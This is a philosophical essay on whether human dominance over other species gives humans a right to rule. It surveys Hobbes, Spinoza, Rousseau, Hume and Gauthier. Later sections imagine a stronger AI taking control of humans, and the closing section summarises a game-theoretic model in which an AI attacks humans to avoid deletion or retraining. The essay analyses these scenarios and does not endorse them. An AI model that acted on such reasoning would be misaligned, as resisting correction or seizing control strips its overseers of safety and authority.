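# Human dominance over other species and the right to govern the future

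## Human power over other species and the question of a right to rule

Human dominance over other species is the ability of humans to decide what happens to most other living things on Earth, including where they live, how many there are, whether they breed and, for farm animals, when they die. Whether humans have a right to decide these things is a separate and old dispute. Some people hold that the power itself confers the right, others base the right on human reason or on loyalty among humans, and others deny that humans have it. The dispute concerns the future as much as the present, because whoever controls the biosphere now largely determines which species will still exist in a thousand years. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because if AI becomes much more capable than people, humans may one day be in the position that other animals are in now.

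### How much humans control

Biologists often compare groups of animals by biomass, the combined weight of all living members, calculated by multiplying head count by average body weight. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues made the newest estimate for mammals. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025), wild mammals on land and at sea weighed about 200 million tonnes in 1850 and weigh about 60 million now. Humans and domesticated animals weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes, some eighteen times as much. Roughly two-thirds of the loss since 1850 happened at sea, much of it caused by industrial hunting.

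Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which draws on a 2023 paper by the same group, gives the clearest breakdown between people and their animals. Humans make up 36 percent of mammal biomass, livestock and pets 59 percent, and wild mammals 5 percent. Cattle alone make up 38 percent, more than humans. The wild figure is the least certain because the researchers had global population reports for only about 6 percent of land mammal species and used a statistical model for the rest. But those few species make up most of the wild biomass, and Our World in Data expects other assumptions to change the wild share by a few percentage points at most.

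Biomass is a rough guide to how much food and living space a group takes up. It does not show how many individuals the group has, since small animals vastly outnumber large ones, or how well the group is doing. The total weight of the world's cattle, for example, is a measure of human power, because people decide how many cattle there are.

Estimates of how much land humans use depend heavily on what counts as use. Crops and permanent pasture covered 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, more than a third of the world's land, according to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) also includes forestry and built-up land, and its areas for 2020 add up to about 64 percent of all land. That total includes a good deal of open woodland that livestock may graze only lightly or not at all.

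Area alone does not distinguish a wheat field from a remote range that a few goats cross. So Matej and colleagues also estimated how much plant growth humans take. They start from net primary production (NPP), the plant matter that grows in a year after plants have met their own energy needs, and on which nearly all land animals ultimately live. Human appropriation of it, or HANPP, is

$$\text{HANPP} = \text{NPP}_{\text{pot}} - \text{NPP}_{\text{eco}}$$

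where $\text{NPP}_{\text{pot}}$ is the growth that would occur in today's climate if nobody used the land, and $\text{NPP}_{\text{eco}}$ is what remains in ecosystems after harvest. For 2020 they put potential growth at 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon and the human share at 11.7 billion, or 19 percent. Harvest, including plants that it kills and leaves behind, accounts for 10.3 billion tonnes. The other 1.4 billion is the net loss of growth from converting land. On cropland the human share reaches 68 percent; on grazing land it is 15.

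Other estimates are higher. Globaïa, which publishes data from the Potsdam Institute's 2026 Planetary Health Check, gives 21 percent. The Earth-system scientist Katherine Richardson, quoted in Lab Manager, put the human share at about 30 percent of the energy that plant growth supplied to living things in pre-industrial times. Baselines and models of what would grow without human use differ, but humans take a very large share by any of these estimates.

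A species can transform the planet without controlling it. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that began filling the air with oxygen some two billion years ago, did so without making any decisions. In *Dominion*, a 2024 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, the philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that humans differ because they make decisions that other animals undergo. People bred wolves into thousands of kinds of dog, and dogs have made no such decisions about people. Even in conservation, ecologists decide how best to protect orangutans, and the orangutans have no say.

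Dominance of this kind is compatible with dependence. Humans could not survive the collapse of the natural systems that feed them, but then a lord of the manor, in a comparison from the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog, could not have survived a revolt by all the peasants at once. (The comparison cuts another way as well. Hardly anyone now thinks that the lord's power over the peasants showed that he was entitled to it.)

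### Counting, deciding and using force

Arguments about human rule often conflate the questions of whose interests count, who may decide, and who may take or keep power by force.

A being's interests can count without giving it a right to govern. A young child's interests count for as much as anyone's, yet nobody thinks the child should run the household, let alone the country. Likewise, showing that pigs' interests count does not by itself show that pigs should have a say in anything, or that humans should stop deciding for them. People also make the reverse mistake of inferring that only human interests matter because only humans are able to decide.

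Whether someone may use force is also a separate question from whether they have a right to rule or would rule well. A kidnap victim may fight her way free, but this gives her no right to govern the kidnapper. A politician who would clearly govern better than the incumbent is not thereby entitled to seize power by force. Someone could therefore consistently think that humans may use force to stop an AI from taking control of them but have no special right to run the planet.

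A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. A dog locked in an overheating car is an example, on the common view that its suffering is bad in itself and not only because it upsets the owner. A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. The owner who left the dog there is a moral agent, and passers-by can fairly blame him. Most adult humans are both agents and patients.

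On the matter of who may decide, most political philosophers separate two things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains. A government has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them, or at least its officials, believe that it has the right to command. A military regime whose decrees the civil service goes on carrying out in that belief has de facto authority, whatever one thinks of the coup. Legitimacy is the moral entitlement to rule, as distinct from the ability to rule or the fact of obedience. An elected president who fled the coup may still have legitimacy although nobody at home follows her orders. (Sociologists in the tradition of Max Weber often use "legitimate" for any rule that its subjects accept, which causes some confusion.)

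By this definition, humans do not have even de facto authority over cattle. A cow goes through the gate because of the fence, the feed or the dog, not because she believes the farmer has a right to send her. Human power over animals is only dominance, and the animals' compliance does not show that they accept it.

The definition of authority also limits what a human right to rule animals could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the liberty to rule, which is justification for giving and enforcing directives, from the power to impose duties on others by giving directives. A full right to rule includes both, along with a claim on the subjects to perform those duties. Animals that are not moral agents cannot have duties, so humans could have at most the liberty to rule them, which means it might be permissible to fence, breed, move and cull them.

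But a ruler can also have claims against outsiders. Foreign states have a duty not to interfere with a legitimate government. If humans have any claim that AI should leave the running of the Earth to them, it looks more like this claim to non-interference than like a claim to a subject's obedience. Unlike a cow, an AI that was a moral agent could have a duty not to interfere.

### From a fact to an entitlement

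The argument from dominance is the inference from the fact that humans control the biosphere to the claim that they are entitled to control its future. People seldom spell it out. In full it goes something like this:

1. Humans decide what happens to most other species.
2. No other species can stop them, or decide in return what happens to humans.
3. Whoever decides what happens to others, when those others cannot stop it, has a right to decide their future.
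4. Therefore humans have a right to decide the future of other species.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and they are true with some exceptions, such as certain viruses and locusts. The word "right" first appears in premise 3. Without that premise, the argument consists of a description of human control and a claim of entitlement that the description does not support. More data would not change this. If the wild share of mammal biomass fell from 5 percent to 1 percent, humans would be more dominant, but the case for their entitlement would be no stronger or weaker.

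The step is easy to miss because some ordinary words have both a factual and an approving sense. Scientists sometimes call humans an ecological success, meaning that humans have a large population, a wide range and a great effect on ecosystems. In everyday speech, a success is something to be proud of. Desmond likes the word and defends the pride, but denies that success could justify "unbridled exploitation". "Dominion" is similar. But in the Genesis passage he quotes, God lets humans have dominion over the fish, the birds and the cattle, so a believer who relies on it is basing the right to rule on God's grant, not on human strength.

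A more careful defender of human rule might drop premise 3 and argue from necessity, which is close to what Desmond does. The argument is that animals cannot join a political debate, so humans have to decide for them, and should do so with the care an adult owes a child. This has some force, because leaving a forest alone is also a decision, and it makes little sense to blame people for deciding when they cannot avoid it.

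But the comparison with childhood supports less than it seems to. Parents hold power for the child's benefit, and only until the child grows up. John Locke argued that no adult is by nature subject to another's commands. Pigs never reach an age when human power over them ends, and farmers do not raise them for the pigs' benefit. An argument from necessity also holds only while nobody else is able to decide. If an AI could look after the orangutans at least as well as human ecologists do, humans would need some other reason for keeping the job.

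### The role-reversal objection

AI also poses a problem for the original argument, because premise 3 applies to whoever has the power, human or not. Suppose an AI came to have the same power over humans that humans now have over cattle. It would decide where people live and how many of them there are, and they could not stop it. Anyone who accepts the argument from dominance then faces a dilemma.

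- If power of this kind entitles its holder to rule, the AI would be entitled to rule humans from the day it was able to. Humans could complain that they had lost, but not that the AI had no right to govern them.
- If power of this kind does not entitle its holder to rule, the AI's strength gives it no title over humans. But human strength gives humans no title over other animals either, and human rule needs another ground.

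This is the role-reversal objection. It applies even if no such AI ever exists, because a general principle must also cover imagined cases. Someone could accept the objection and still believe, for reasons other than power, that humans ought to govern.

A defender of the argument could accept that the stronger AI would have the right to rule. That is consistent, but it leaves humans with a right that disappears exactly when they would need it, much as Jean-Jacques Rousseau complained of the supposed right of the strongest. The defender could instead rewrite premise 3 to cover only human power. Being human, rather than having power, would then justify the right, and the defender would have to explain why being human matters so much. Limiting the premise to power guided by reason raises the same problem, since the defender would have to explain why reason matters so much, and an AI might have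 reason too.

People have proposed several grounds for a right to govern, and on some of them humans would have to share the right or give it up:

- Power itself gives the right to whoever has it.
- Justice holds only between parties of comparable power, so humans do other animals no injustice by ruling them.
- Humans may put humans first because they are human.
- Humans may govern because they are moral agents, able to recognise moral reasons and answer for what they do.
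- The interests of every sentient being (every being that can feel) count equally, so a right to govern depends on how well the ruler serves all of them.
- More capable AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place in shaping the future, a view known as successionism.

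## The view that power itself gives a right

"Might makes right" refers to several claims that people often confuse. Three of the oldest come from speakers in Greek texts of the fifth and fourth centuries BC, and only one of those speakers says that the strong have a right to what they take.

In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, defines justice as the advantage of the stronger. He means that every government makes laws to suit itself, democratic laws in a democracy and tyrannical ones under a tyrant, and then calls it just to obey them. This may be a shrewd account of how people come to use the word "just", but it does not give anyone a right to rule. Thrasymachus also compares rulers to shepherds, who fatten sheep to be eaten, not for the sheep's own good. Socrates replies that a shepherd's skill, as such, aims at the good of the flock. Thrasymachus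 may be closer to the truth about sheep, since farmers do raise lambs for slaughter.

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Callicles claims that the better and more capable have a natural right to more than others, and that laws are a device the weak majority uses to restrain the strong. As evidence, he cites the behaviour of other animals and the story of Heracles, who drove off Geryon's cattle without buying them or receiving them as a gift. Socrates replies that the many together are stronger than any one strong man, so by this standard their laws of equality are naturally just. Callicles then says that by "stronger" he meant wiser and braver, not physically stronger. This is a claim about merit, so it needs a separate defence.

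In 416 BC Athens demanded that the small neutral island of Melos submit. In Thucydides' history, the Athenian envoys refuse to discuss justice, saying that it applies only between parties with equal power to compel each other. They add that gods and men rule wherever they can, and that the Melians would do the same in their place. The Melians answered that Athens had an interest in preserving appeals to fairness, since it might fall one day too. Athens took the town, killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Xenophon reports that when news reached Athens in 405 BC that Sparta had destroyed its fleet, nobody there slept that night, for fear of the same treatment. David Hume later made a milder version of the envoys' claim about justice, applied to creatures too weak to make humans feel their resentment.

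None of these speakers gives much of an argument that power gives a right. Thomas Hobbes and Baruch Spinoza argued for this view in the seventeenth century, and both applied it to animals.

### Hobbes on irresistible power

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the state of nature, a condition without government. There is no common power to make law, and therefore no injustice. People there have a weak kind of right, the right of nature, which chapter 14 defines as "the liberty each man hath to use his own power" to preserve his life by whatever means he judges best. Since almost anything might help a person stay alive, everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies.

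In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, "Of the Kingdom of God by Nature", Hobbes argues that God's right to rule and afflict people comes from his power. God has this right "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent". Hobbes denies that it rests on gratitude people owe God for creating them.

The argument starts from the right that everyone has to everything, which includes a right to reign over everybody else. Nobody can secure this right by force, because people are roughly equal, since the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with help. So for their own safety they give up the right and set up a sovereign by agreement. But a man whose power nobody could resist would have had no reason to give it up, because he could have defended himself and ruled the rest as he saw fit. God has such power, so dominion over people belongs to him by nature.

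Hobbes argues that everyone, weak or strong, starts with the right to rule, and that irresistible strength only removes the reason for giving it up. The right does not depend on anybody's guilt. Job was innocent, and God answered his complaints by asking where Job had been when God laid the foundations of the earth. Hobbes says God could justly have afflicted Adam even if Adam had never sinned, just as he afflicts other living creatures that cannot sin. The argument would also apply to any man with irresistible power and, by the same reasoning, to a machine.

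In an earlier book, *De Cive* (1642), Hobbes argues that people acquire a right over animals as they acquire it over other people, by force. If a man in the state of nature may subdue or kill other men whenever it seems to serve his good, he may certainly do the same to animals, taming the useful ones and waging perpetual war on the rest. Hobbes does not base this right on Genesis. If it came from Scripture, he reasons, people who had never received Scripture could not rightfully have killed an animal for food, while animals could have eaten them without doing them any wrong, which he thought a very hard condition. He therefore holds that animals may kill people by the same right by which people may kill them.

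Hobbes's distinction between two kinds of captive shows how little this permission includes. A defeated man owes his lord obedience if he promised it in return for his life and the lord then trusts him to walk about unchained. A slave in chains owes nothing, because his master has not trusted him and so there is no contract between them. He breaks no law of nature if he runs away or even kills his master. Farm animals are in the same position as the chained slave. In Hobbes's view they cannot make covenants, because they do not understand speech, so a bull that gores a farmer does him no wrong. Hobbes does not even count animals as subjects of God, since they understand no commands, and he treats talk of God's "kingdom" over them as a metaphor.

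### Bramhall's objection

John Bramhall, the Anglican bishop of Derry, attacked this doctrine in a long dispute with Hobbes about free will, published in 1656 as *The Questions Concerning Liberty, Necessity, and Chance*. He thought it turned God into a tyrant, since no one could praise the goodness of a God who created millions of people to burn for what they could not help.

Hobbes replied that "tyrant" had once simply meant a king, and that God's justice is nothing but the power he exercises in giving blessings and afflictions. Animals suffer but cannot sin, so Hobbes asked whose act they were being punished for if all affliction was punishment. Bramhall might say that their suffering is brief, but Hobbes answered that the length of a punishment affects whether it is cruel, not whether it is just, because if punishing the innocent is unjust, it is equally unjust for an hour or for ever.

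This argument works against Bramhall, who accepted that God may let animals suffer, but not against someone who thinks that animal suffering counts against any ruler able to prevent it. It also does not answer Bramhall's main complaint, because if a ruler's justice is only the exercise of power, calling him just is not praise.

Bramhall and Hobbes also argued about the human right over animals. Bramhall was offended that Hobbes compared killing men with slaughtering beasts. He said that plants exist for the animals and animals for man, and that God gave man animals as food but forbade the shedding of human blood. Hobbes asked why the ox should exist for man's sake any more than man for the lion's, since lions eat men just as men eat oxen. He added that lions had been free to eat people long before anyone had permission from Scripture to eat meat. He agreed that humans have more power than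 other animals and traced it mainly to speech, which lets them join forces and work out general rules. But on his account, this gives humans only more power than the lion, not a special right.

Bramhall had an answer to the question about the lion, since he believed that God had granted humans dominion over the animals. Unlike a right based on power, this right would survive the arrival of a creature stronger than humans, though only for people who believe God granted it.

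### Spinoza on big fish and small ones

For Hobbes, a right is a permission to use one's power. Spinoza, in *A Theological-Political Treatise* (1670), equates right with power, so a thing has a right to do whatever it has the power to do. He argues that because nature has fitted fish for swimming and large fish for eating small ones, fish possess the water and "the greater devour the less by sovereign natural right".

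Spinoza recognises no difference in natural right between humans and other things, or between sane people and mad ones. A fool has as much right to follow his appetites as a wise man has to follow reason, and is no more bound to live wisely than a cat is to live like a lion. Natural right forbids only what nobody wants and nobody can do.

The philosopher John Grey, in *The Metaphysics of Natural Right in Spinoza*, lays out the reasoning roughly as follows:

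1. The power of nature is the power of God.
2. God has supreme right over all things.
3. So nature has the right to do everything it can.
4. The power of nature as a whole is nothing but the power of all individual things together.
5. So each individual thing has the right to do everything it can.

Many scholars have thought this argument valid once Spinoza's wider metaphysics is added. Grey disagrees, because what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. It is true in special cases such as weight, since if a bicycle weighs less than twenty pounds, so does each of its parts. But Spinoza himself holds that nature, considered as God, is free and unchanging, and that particular things are neither. The word "nature" also changes its meaning during the argument, from the single substance that Spinoza identifies with God to the sum of all finite things.

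Spinoza's last, unfinished book, the *Political Treatise*, gives a better version of the argument. Spinoza says there that God's right is God's power, and that the power of each natural thing is the power of God at work in it, so each thing has as much right as it has power. Grey thinks this version is valid given Spinoza's system. But the reader must accept that system, in which everything that exists is in God, and must also accept that God's right consists in his power. Bramhall had refused to grant Hobbes this second claim, and a reader who also rejects it has no reason to accept that a pike's right consists in its power.

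Spinoza applies this view to animals in a note to proposition 37 in the fourth part of his *Ethics* (1677). He attributes the law against slaughtering them to "vain superstition and womanish pity". He writes that humans have the same rights over animals as animals have over humans, but that humans' right is far greater because power determines right. He does not deny that animals feel, but he thinks people may still use them as they please.

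The note contains a second argument, which has little to do with power. Spinoza holds that reason teaches people to seek the company of other people because they share a nature, and what is good for one is good for the others. Animals have a different nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Benedict De Spinoza* traces this argument to his egoism, the view that reason directs each person to his or her own advantage. On this view, a farmer has reason to care about the welfare of his stock only where his own welfare depends on it. The article questions whether Spinoza's first principles support this conclusion. If they do, an AI with a nature unlike that of humans would have no more reason to spare people than people have to spare oxen, unless it found them useful.

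Spinoza opposed tyranny and thought that his doctrine would restrain it. He argued that a sovereign keeps the right to command only as long as he can enforce his will, so he has to consult the public good or lose his throne. This gives a king good reason to rule well, but only if his subjects are able to revolt. Cattle cannot revolt against humans, and people might not be able to revolt against a sufficiently powerful AI that ruled them.

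### What force leaves out

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argues against the supposed right of the strongest. He says a strong ruler would want such a right because nobody is strong enough to remain master forever, so the ruler needs his subjects to believe that they ought to obey. But he replies that force is a physical power. People yield to it out of necessity, or at most out of prudence, and neither is a duty.

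Rousseau next supposes that force does create right. The right must then go wherever the force goes. Whoever overpowers the strongest man inherits his right, and a subject who can disobey without being caught is entitled to disobey, so all that matters is becoming the strongest. Yet a duty is supposed to bind even someone who could get away with breaking it. While the force lasts, people obey because they have to, and saying that they ought to adds nothing. Once the force fails, the duty ends too. "What kind of right is that which perishes when force fails?" Rousseau asks, and he concludes that the word "right" adds nothing to the word "force". Likewise, if the human right over cattle lasts exactly as long as humans can hold them, calling it a right adds nothing to the fact that humans can hold them.

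He also considers the religious reply that all power comes from God. He says that all sickness comes from God too, and nobody thinks this forbids calling a doctor.

Rousseau's last example is a brigand who stops him at the edge of a wood. Rousseau must hand over his purse because the brigand has a pistol, but he thinks that if he could keep it, his conscience plainly would not oblige him to give it up. Spinoza had used nearly the same case ninety years earlier. A robber makes him promise to hand over his goods, and Spinoza says he has every right to promise and then trick the robber. Both philosophers think the victim may keep his property if he can. Rousseau infers that the robber had no right to it, whereas on Spinoza's principles the robber had a right to take it and the victim had a right to keep it.

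John Locke had also used a robber as an example, in the chapter on conquest in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). A man breaks into a house and forces the owner at knifepoint to sign away his estate. Nobody would say that the robber now has title to it, and Locke argues that a king who conquers a country in an unjust war has no better title. The main difference Locke sees is that great robbers are honored and punish the small ones.

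Even a conqueror with justice on his side gains only limited rights over the conquered. He has power over the lives of those who took part in the unjust war, because they forfeited their lives by taking part. He has no such power over their children or over people who stayed out of the war, and he may take property only to make good his losses. His rights come from the wrong that the losers did, not from his strength.

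In Locke's account, conquest gives a right only over those who waged an unjust war, so it does little to justify human power over farm animals. He compares a violent aggressor to a wolf or a lion, which people may kill because it is dangerous, but sheep pose no such danger. Locke himself did not conclude that this power was unjustified, because he thought, like Bramhall, that the lower animals exist for human use and that God had granted them to mankind. A reader who accepts his account of conquest but rejects the divine grant needs another justification for human power over farm animals.

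### A liberty that binds nobody

Hobbes and Spinoza did not need to claim that the weak have a duty to obey, because the "right" to rule in their arguments is only a liberty. This gives them a good answer to Rousseau, who assumes that if the strong have a right to rule, the weak must have that duty.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld made the distinction precise in 1913. A person has a liberty against someone else to do something when he owes them no duty not to do it. He has a claim against someone when that person owes him a duty. Suppose two strangers on a train both see the last unreserved seat. Each is at liberty to take it, so the one who gets there first does not wrong the other. If one of them had reserved the seat, she would have a claim to it, and the other would have a duty to stay out of it or get up.

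Hobbes's definition of the right of nature as a liberty fits this well, as does his remark that man and beast may each kill the other. *De Cive* also speaks of an obligation to obey irresistible power, but Hobbes explains it by the fear and hopelessness of the weak, and Rousseau would call obeying for those reasons prudence. Spinoza is also better read this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Spinoza's Political Philosophy* credits him with sharp criticism of ordinary ideas of right and duty, so he was not trying to give rulers a better version of the ordinary right.

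If "right" means only liberty, Hobbes and Spinoza can defend the step from power to right, and the argument from dominance can succeed. Its conclusion is that humans do no wrong when they decide what becomes of other species. This conclusion is substantive, because critics of human rule deny it. The position also has the merit of not depending on any special human dignity, since it applies equally to humans and lions.

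But this liberty is much less than most people mean by a human right to govern the future, because it gives nobody a duty to respect what humans decide. If a generation sets aside a forest for a thousand years, its liberty to do so doesn't oblige the next generation, or anyone else, to leave the trees standing. If an activist opens the cages on a mink farm, the farmer can sue, but his claim comes from property law and not from human dominance over mink.

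The position is also hard to confine to animals. On this view, there is no injustice where no common power makes law, so killing the Melians would be no more unjust than killing sheep. If two castaways were on an island outside any state and one tortured the other for amusement, Hobbes could say that the torturer broke a law of nature, since *Leviathan* condemns pointless cruelty because it tends to bring on war, but not that the torturer did the victim an injustice. Most people would say that the victim did suffer an injustice. If they are right, a being can be wronged where there is no law or agreement, so the lack of either between humans and pigs does not show that humans cannot wrong pigs.

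Humans would feel this drawback most in the case that the role-reversal objection imagines. A consistent follower of Hobbes or Spinoza would have to say that a stronger AI was at liberty to take over the Earth, and that humans would have a liberty to resist but no claim that it could violate. Hobbes thought that nobody can give up the right to resist an attacker who comes to kill him, so humans would have no duty to submit, but this would leave them no better placed than an ox, which has no duty to submit to a butcher. People who argue that AI should replace humanity because it is evolution's next step also treat winning as the source of a right.

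Unlike an ox, an AI could understand a promise and make one, and this difference matters to both Hobbes and Spinoza. Humans might therefore try to obtain by agreement the claim that their power does not give them, but neither philosopher offers much hope that the agreement would last. Hobbes held that covenants without the sword are only words, and Spinoza held that a compact is void once it stops being useful to the party who would have to keep it. On their view, a treaty with an AI would protect humans only while they could make breaking it worse for the AI than keeping it.

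## The view that justice holds only between parties of comparable power

Power can also matter to justice without giving the strong a right to rule. On this view, justice is a set of rules that people have reason to keep with those who can help or hurt them, and the rules do not apply to creatures that can do neither. The Athenians at Melos used a crude version of this idea to justify a siege. Hume and, two centuries later, the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued for it much better.

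### Hume's powerless creatures

In *Of Justice*, the third section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful to society. He tests this by considering different circumstances. If nature supplied everything in unlimited amounts, property would be pointless, just as nobody now owns the air. If people cared about strangers as much as about themselves, they would not need promises. After a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them afloat, whoever owns it. Hume thinks the rules of justice stop binding anyone in each case because they are no longer useful.

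Hume then imagines a rational species living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that it could not resist them or make them feel its resentment, however badly they provoked it. He thinks humanity would require people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but justice would require nothing. The creatures could own things only for as long as humans let them. He adds, "This is plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals".

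Hume's imagined creatures are rational, so he is not excluding animals from justice for lack of reason. He leaves it to others to decide how much reason animals have. *Hume on Resentment* explains that the equality he requires is the ability to make others feel the effects of one's resentment, so an ox that merely resented the goad would not qualify. Humans would also fail this test if they lived alongside an AI they could not resist.

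On Hume's account, people have a real duty to treat animals gently, and a man who tortures a horse for fun does wrong. But the horse has no claim of its own to protect it when people stop being kind or when somebody wants its pasture.

Hume's argument has a gap, though. A rule against taking the creatures' food would be very useful to the creatures and useless only to the humans, so Hume has to leave the creatures out of the society whose benefit he is measuring. He says that dealings between such unequal parties could not be called society, but that is close to what he needs to prove.

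Hume's other examples are awkward for him too. He writes that Europeans' superiority over American Indians "tempted us to imagine" that Europeans stood to Indians as humans stand to animals, and that the Europeans then abandoned justice and even humanity. Hume evidently disapproves, and "imagine" suggests that he thought they had misjudged the gap. But if they had judged it correctly, his argument would have left the Indians with only a claim to kindness. He also says that men acting together are strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, and that women commonly escape it by charming individual men out of the alliance. In this case, too, the weaker party gets its rights because it has some power.

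### Gauthier's bargain

Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the most developed modern theory of this kind. It is a form of contractarianism, the view that moral rules get their force from mutual agreement (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contractarianism*). The parties to the agreement care about their own interests and not about one another's, and Gauthier wanted to show that even they would have reason to be moral.

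Cooperation often poses a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both cheat than if both keep their word. Gauthier answers that a rational person would become someone who keeps agreements with others of the same sort, because such people can trust each other and so get the benefits of working together. Many commentators doubt this, because someone who gains by seeming trustworthy may gain even more by cheating when nobody can tell.

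As for the terms, Gauthier compares what each party gives up. If $u_0$ is what a person would get without an agreement, $u_{\max}$ the most she could hope for from one, and $u$ what she is offered, her relative concession is

$$\frac{u_{\max}-u}{u_{\max}-u_0}$$

Rational bargainers choose the terms on which the largest such concession is as small as possible. Suppose Anna can earn 20 alone, Ben can earn 40, and together they can earn 100. Anna could hope for at most 60, since Ben would refuse less than 40, and Ben could hope for at most 80. If Anna gets 40 and Ben 60, each concedes half of what they might have gained. Any other split makes one of them concede more than half. (In 2013 Gauthier gave up the idea that this was a bargain between people each maximising their own gain, but he kept a similar rule for sharing the benefits.)

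The result of the bargain depends heavily on what each could get without an agreement. If Ben could rob Anna, she might accept much worse terms to stop him. Gauthier therefore requires that nobody come to the bargain with gains made by worsening someone else's position, a condition he adapts from Locke. He illustrates why with a story about masters who free their slaves to save the cost of guards and whips, expecting them to keep serving voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves see no reason to keep to terms they accepted only under threat of whipping.

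On this view, justice protects people whose willing cooperation is worth having, but it does not protect an ox. The farmer already gets the ox's labour for the price of feed, a harness and a fence, so an agreement would bring him little more. Whether animals are protected depends on whether self-interested people would gain by accepting limits on how they treat them. Animals' inability to consent expressly cannot be what excludes them because, as Eggers points out in *Applied ethics: A challenge to contractarianism*, Gauthier's agreement is purely hypothetical.

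Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit excludes animals, the unborn, and people born with severe disabilities. He also acknowledged that when two parties are unequal, one may do best by coercing the other, and would then have no reason under his theory to hold back.

### People and animals with nothing to offer

The British political philosopher Brian Barry objected to this view in *Theories of Justice* (1989), arguing that people ordinarily think justice matters most where power is most unequal, as when an orphan is at the mercy of a cruel guardian. Barry called the approach of Hobbes and Gauthier "justice as mutual advantage". He preferred "justice as impartiality", on which terms are fair if people could reasonably accept them whatever their bargaining strength. John Rawls had similarly objected that bargaining without moral limits would give "to each according to his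 threat advantage".

Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that the social contract tradition conflates the question of who chooses the principles of justice with the question of whom those principles are meant to benefit. A man with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to help choose the principles, but others can still choose them partly for his sake. She thinks the same is true of animals. She also does not accept gentle usage as a substitute for justice. An owner who starves a dog wrongs it, and Nussbaum thinks compassion alone leaves out that wrong, since people can also feel compassion for a dog with cancer that nobody has wronged.

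One contractarian reply is that these objections assume the duties they are meant to prove. *David Gauthiers kontraktualistische Moralbegründung* takes a similar view. It acknowledges that Gauthier's theory has implications about slavery and animals that most people would reject, and that contractarians cannot avoid all of them. It argues that whether to accept them depends partly on whether practical reason is only a matter of finding means to one's ends. This is a fair point, but a contractarian who makes it must also accept that the orphan's guardian has no reason to treat her justly if she has nothing to offer and nobody else cares.

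Other contractarians try to bring more beings inside the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts:

- Lawrence Becker argues that many disabled people can contribute if others make accommodations for them, and that everybody would gain from insurance that guarantees decent care to those who cannot.
- Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis argue that people who depend on others contribute by trusting them, because widespread trust makes agreements cheaper to enforce.
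- Andrew Cohen argues that animals can get their standing through people who care about them. Bob might refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she accepts duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane then hurts Rosko, she wrongs the dog as well as Bob.

Becker's insurance argument appeals to healthy people because they might become disabled, though those at low risk would want to pay less. It doesn't extend to animals, because nobody expects to become one. The argument from trust might cover a guide dog, but a farmer gains nothing from a broiler chicken's trust. The case for protecting animals therefore rests mostly on Cohen's argument, and Julia Tanner objects that it makes an animal's standing depend on what the bargainers happen to like. Many people would insist on protection for dogs, but far fewer would for broiler chickens. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016),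 Cohen maintains that contractarianism can still require decent treatment for many animals, while allowing that some beings have more moral standing than others. This offers animals more than Gauthier did, but their protection still depends on humans who care about them.

The philosopher Charles Mills raised a different worry in *The Racial Contract* (1997), arguing that white people had in effect agreed among themselves to exploit everyone else. A contractarian can answer that shutting out people who could cooperate is irrational, because it wastes what they could contribute. This answer fails where the stronger group can easily take the contribution by force, as farmers take milk from cows.

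### A game between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the idea of mutual advantage to AI. They ask how people could live safely with AI systems that have different goals and are about as capable as humans, or somewhat more. They propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Their reason is human safety, and the argument does not depend on whether the systems can feel anything.

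They start from present law, under which an AI is the property of the company that made it. The company has good reason to delete or retrain a system that pursues goals of its own, and the system has good reason to prevent this. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disable the other for good, or leave the other alone. The AI's payoff comes first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
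|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at this stage. The humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects the humans to destroy it if they can.

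In Salib and Goldstein's model, a right not to be deleted could lead an AI to obey humans who exploit it, but only under some payoffs. If a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, the right could raise the AI's payoff for obeying to 1,500, leaving the humans with 3,500. The AI would then obey, because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. If the attack were worth 3,999, no such arrangement would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave the humans with less than 2,999, and they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. The AI would also doubt that humans would respect the right for long, because everything it gained would come at their expense.

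Both sides gain from trade. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts can enforce a contract for a vaccine, but a treaty against attacking would be worthless because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. In the model, each exchange gives both parties a payoff of 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each has 5,001, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would have brought.

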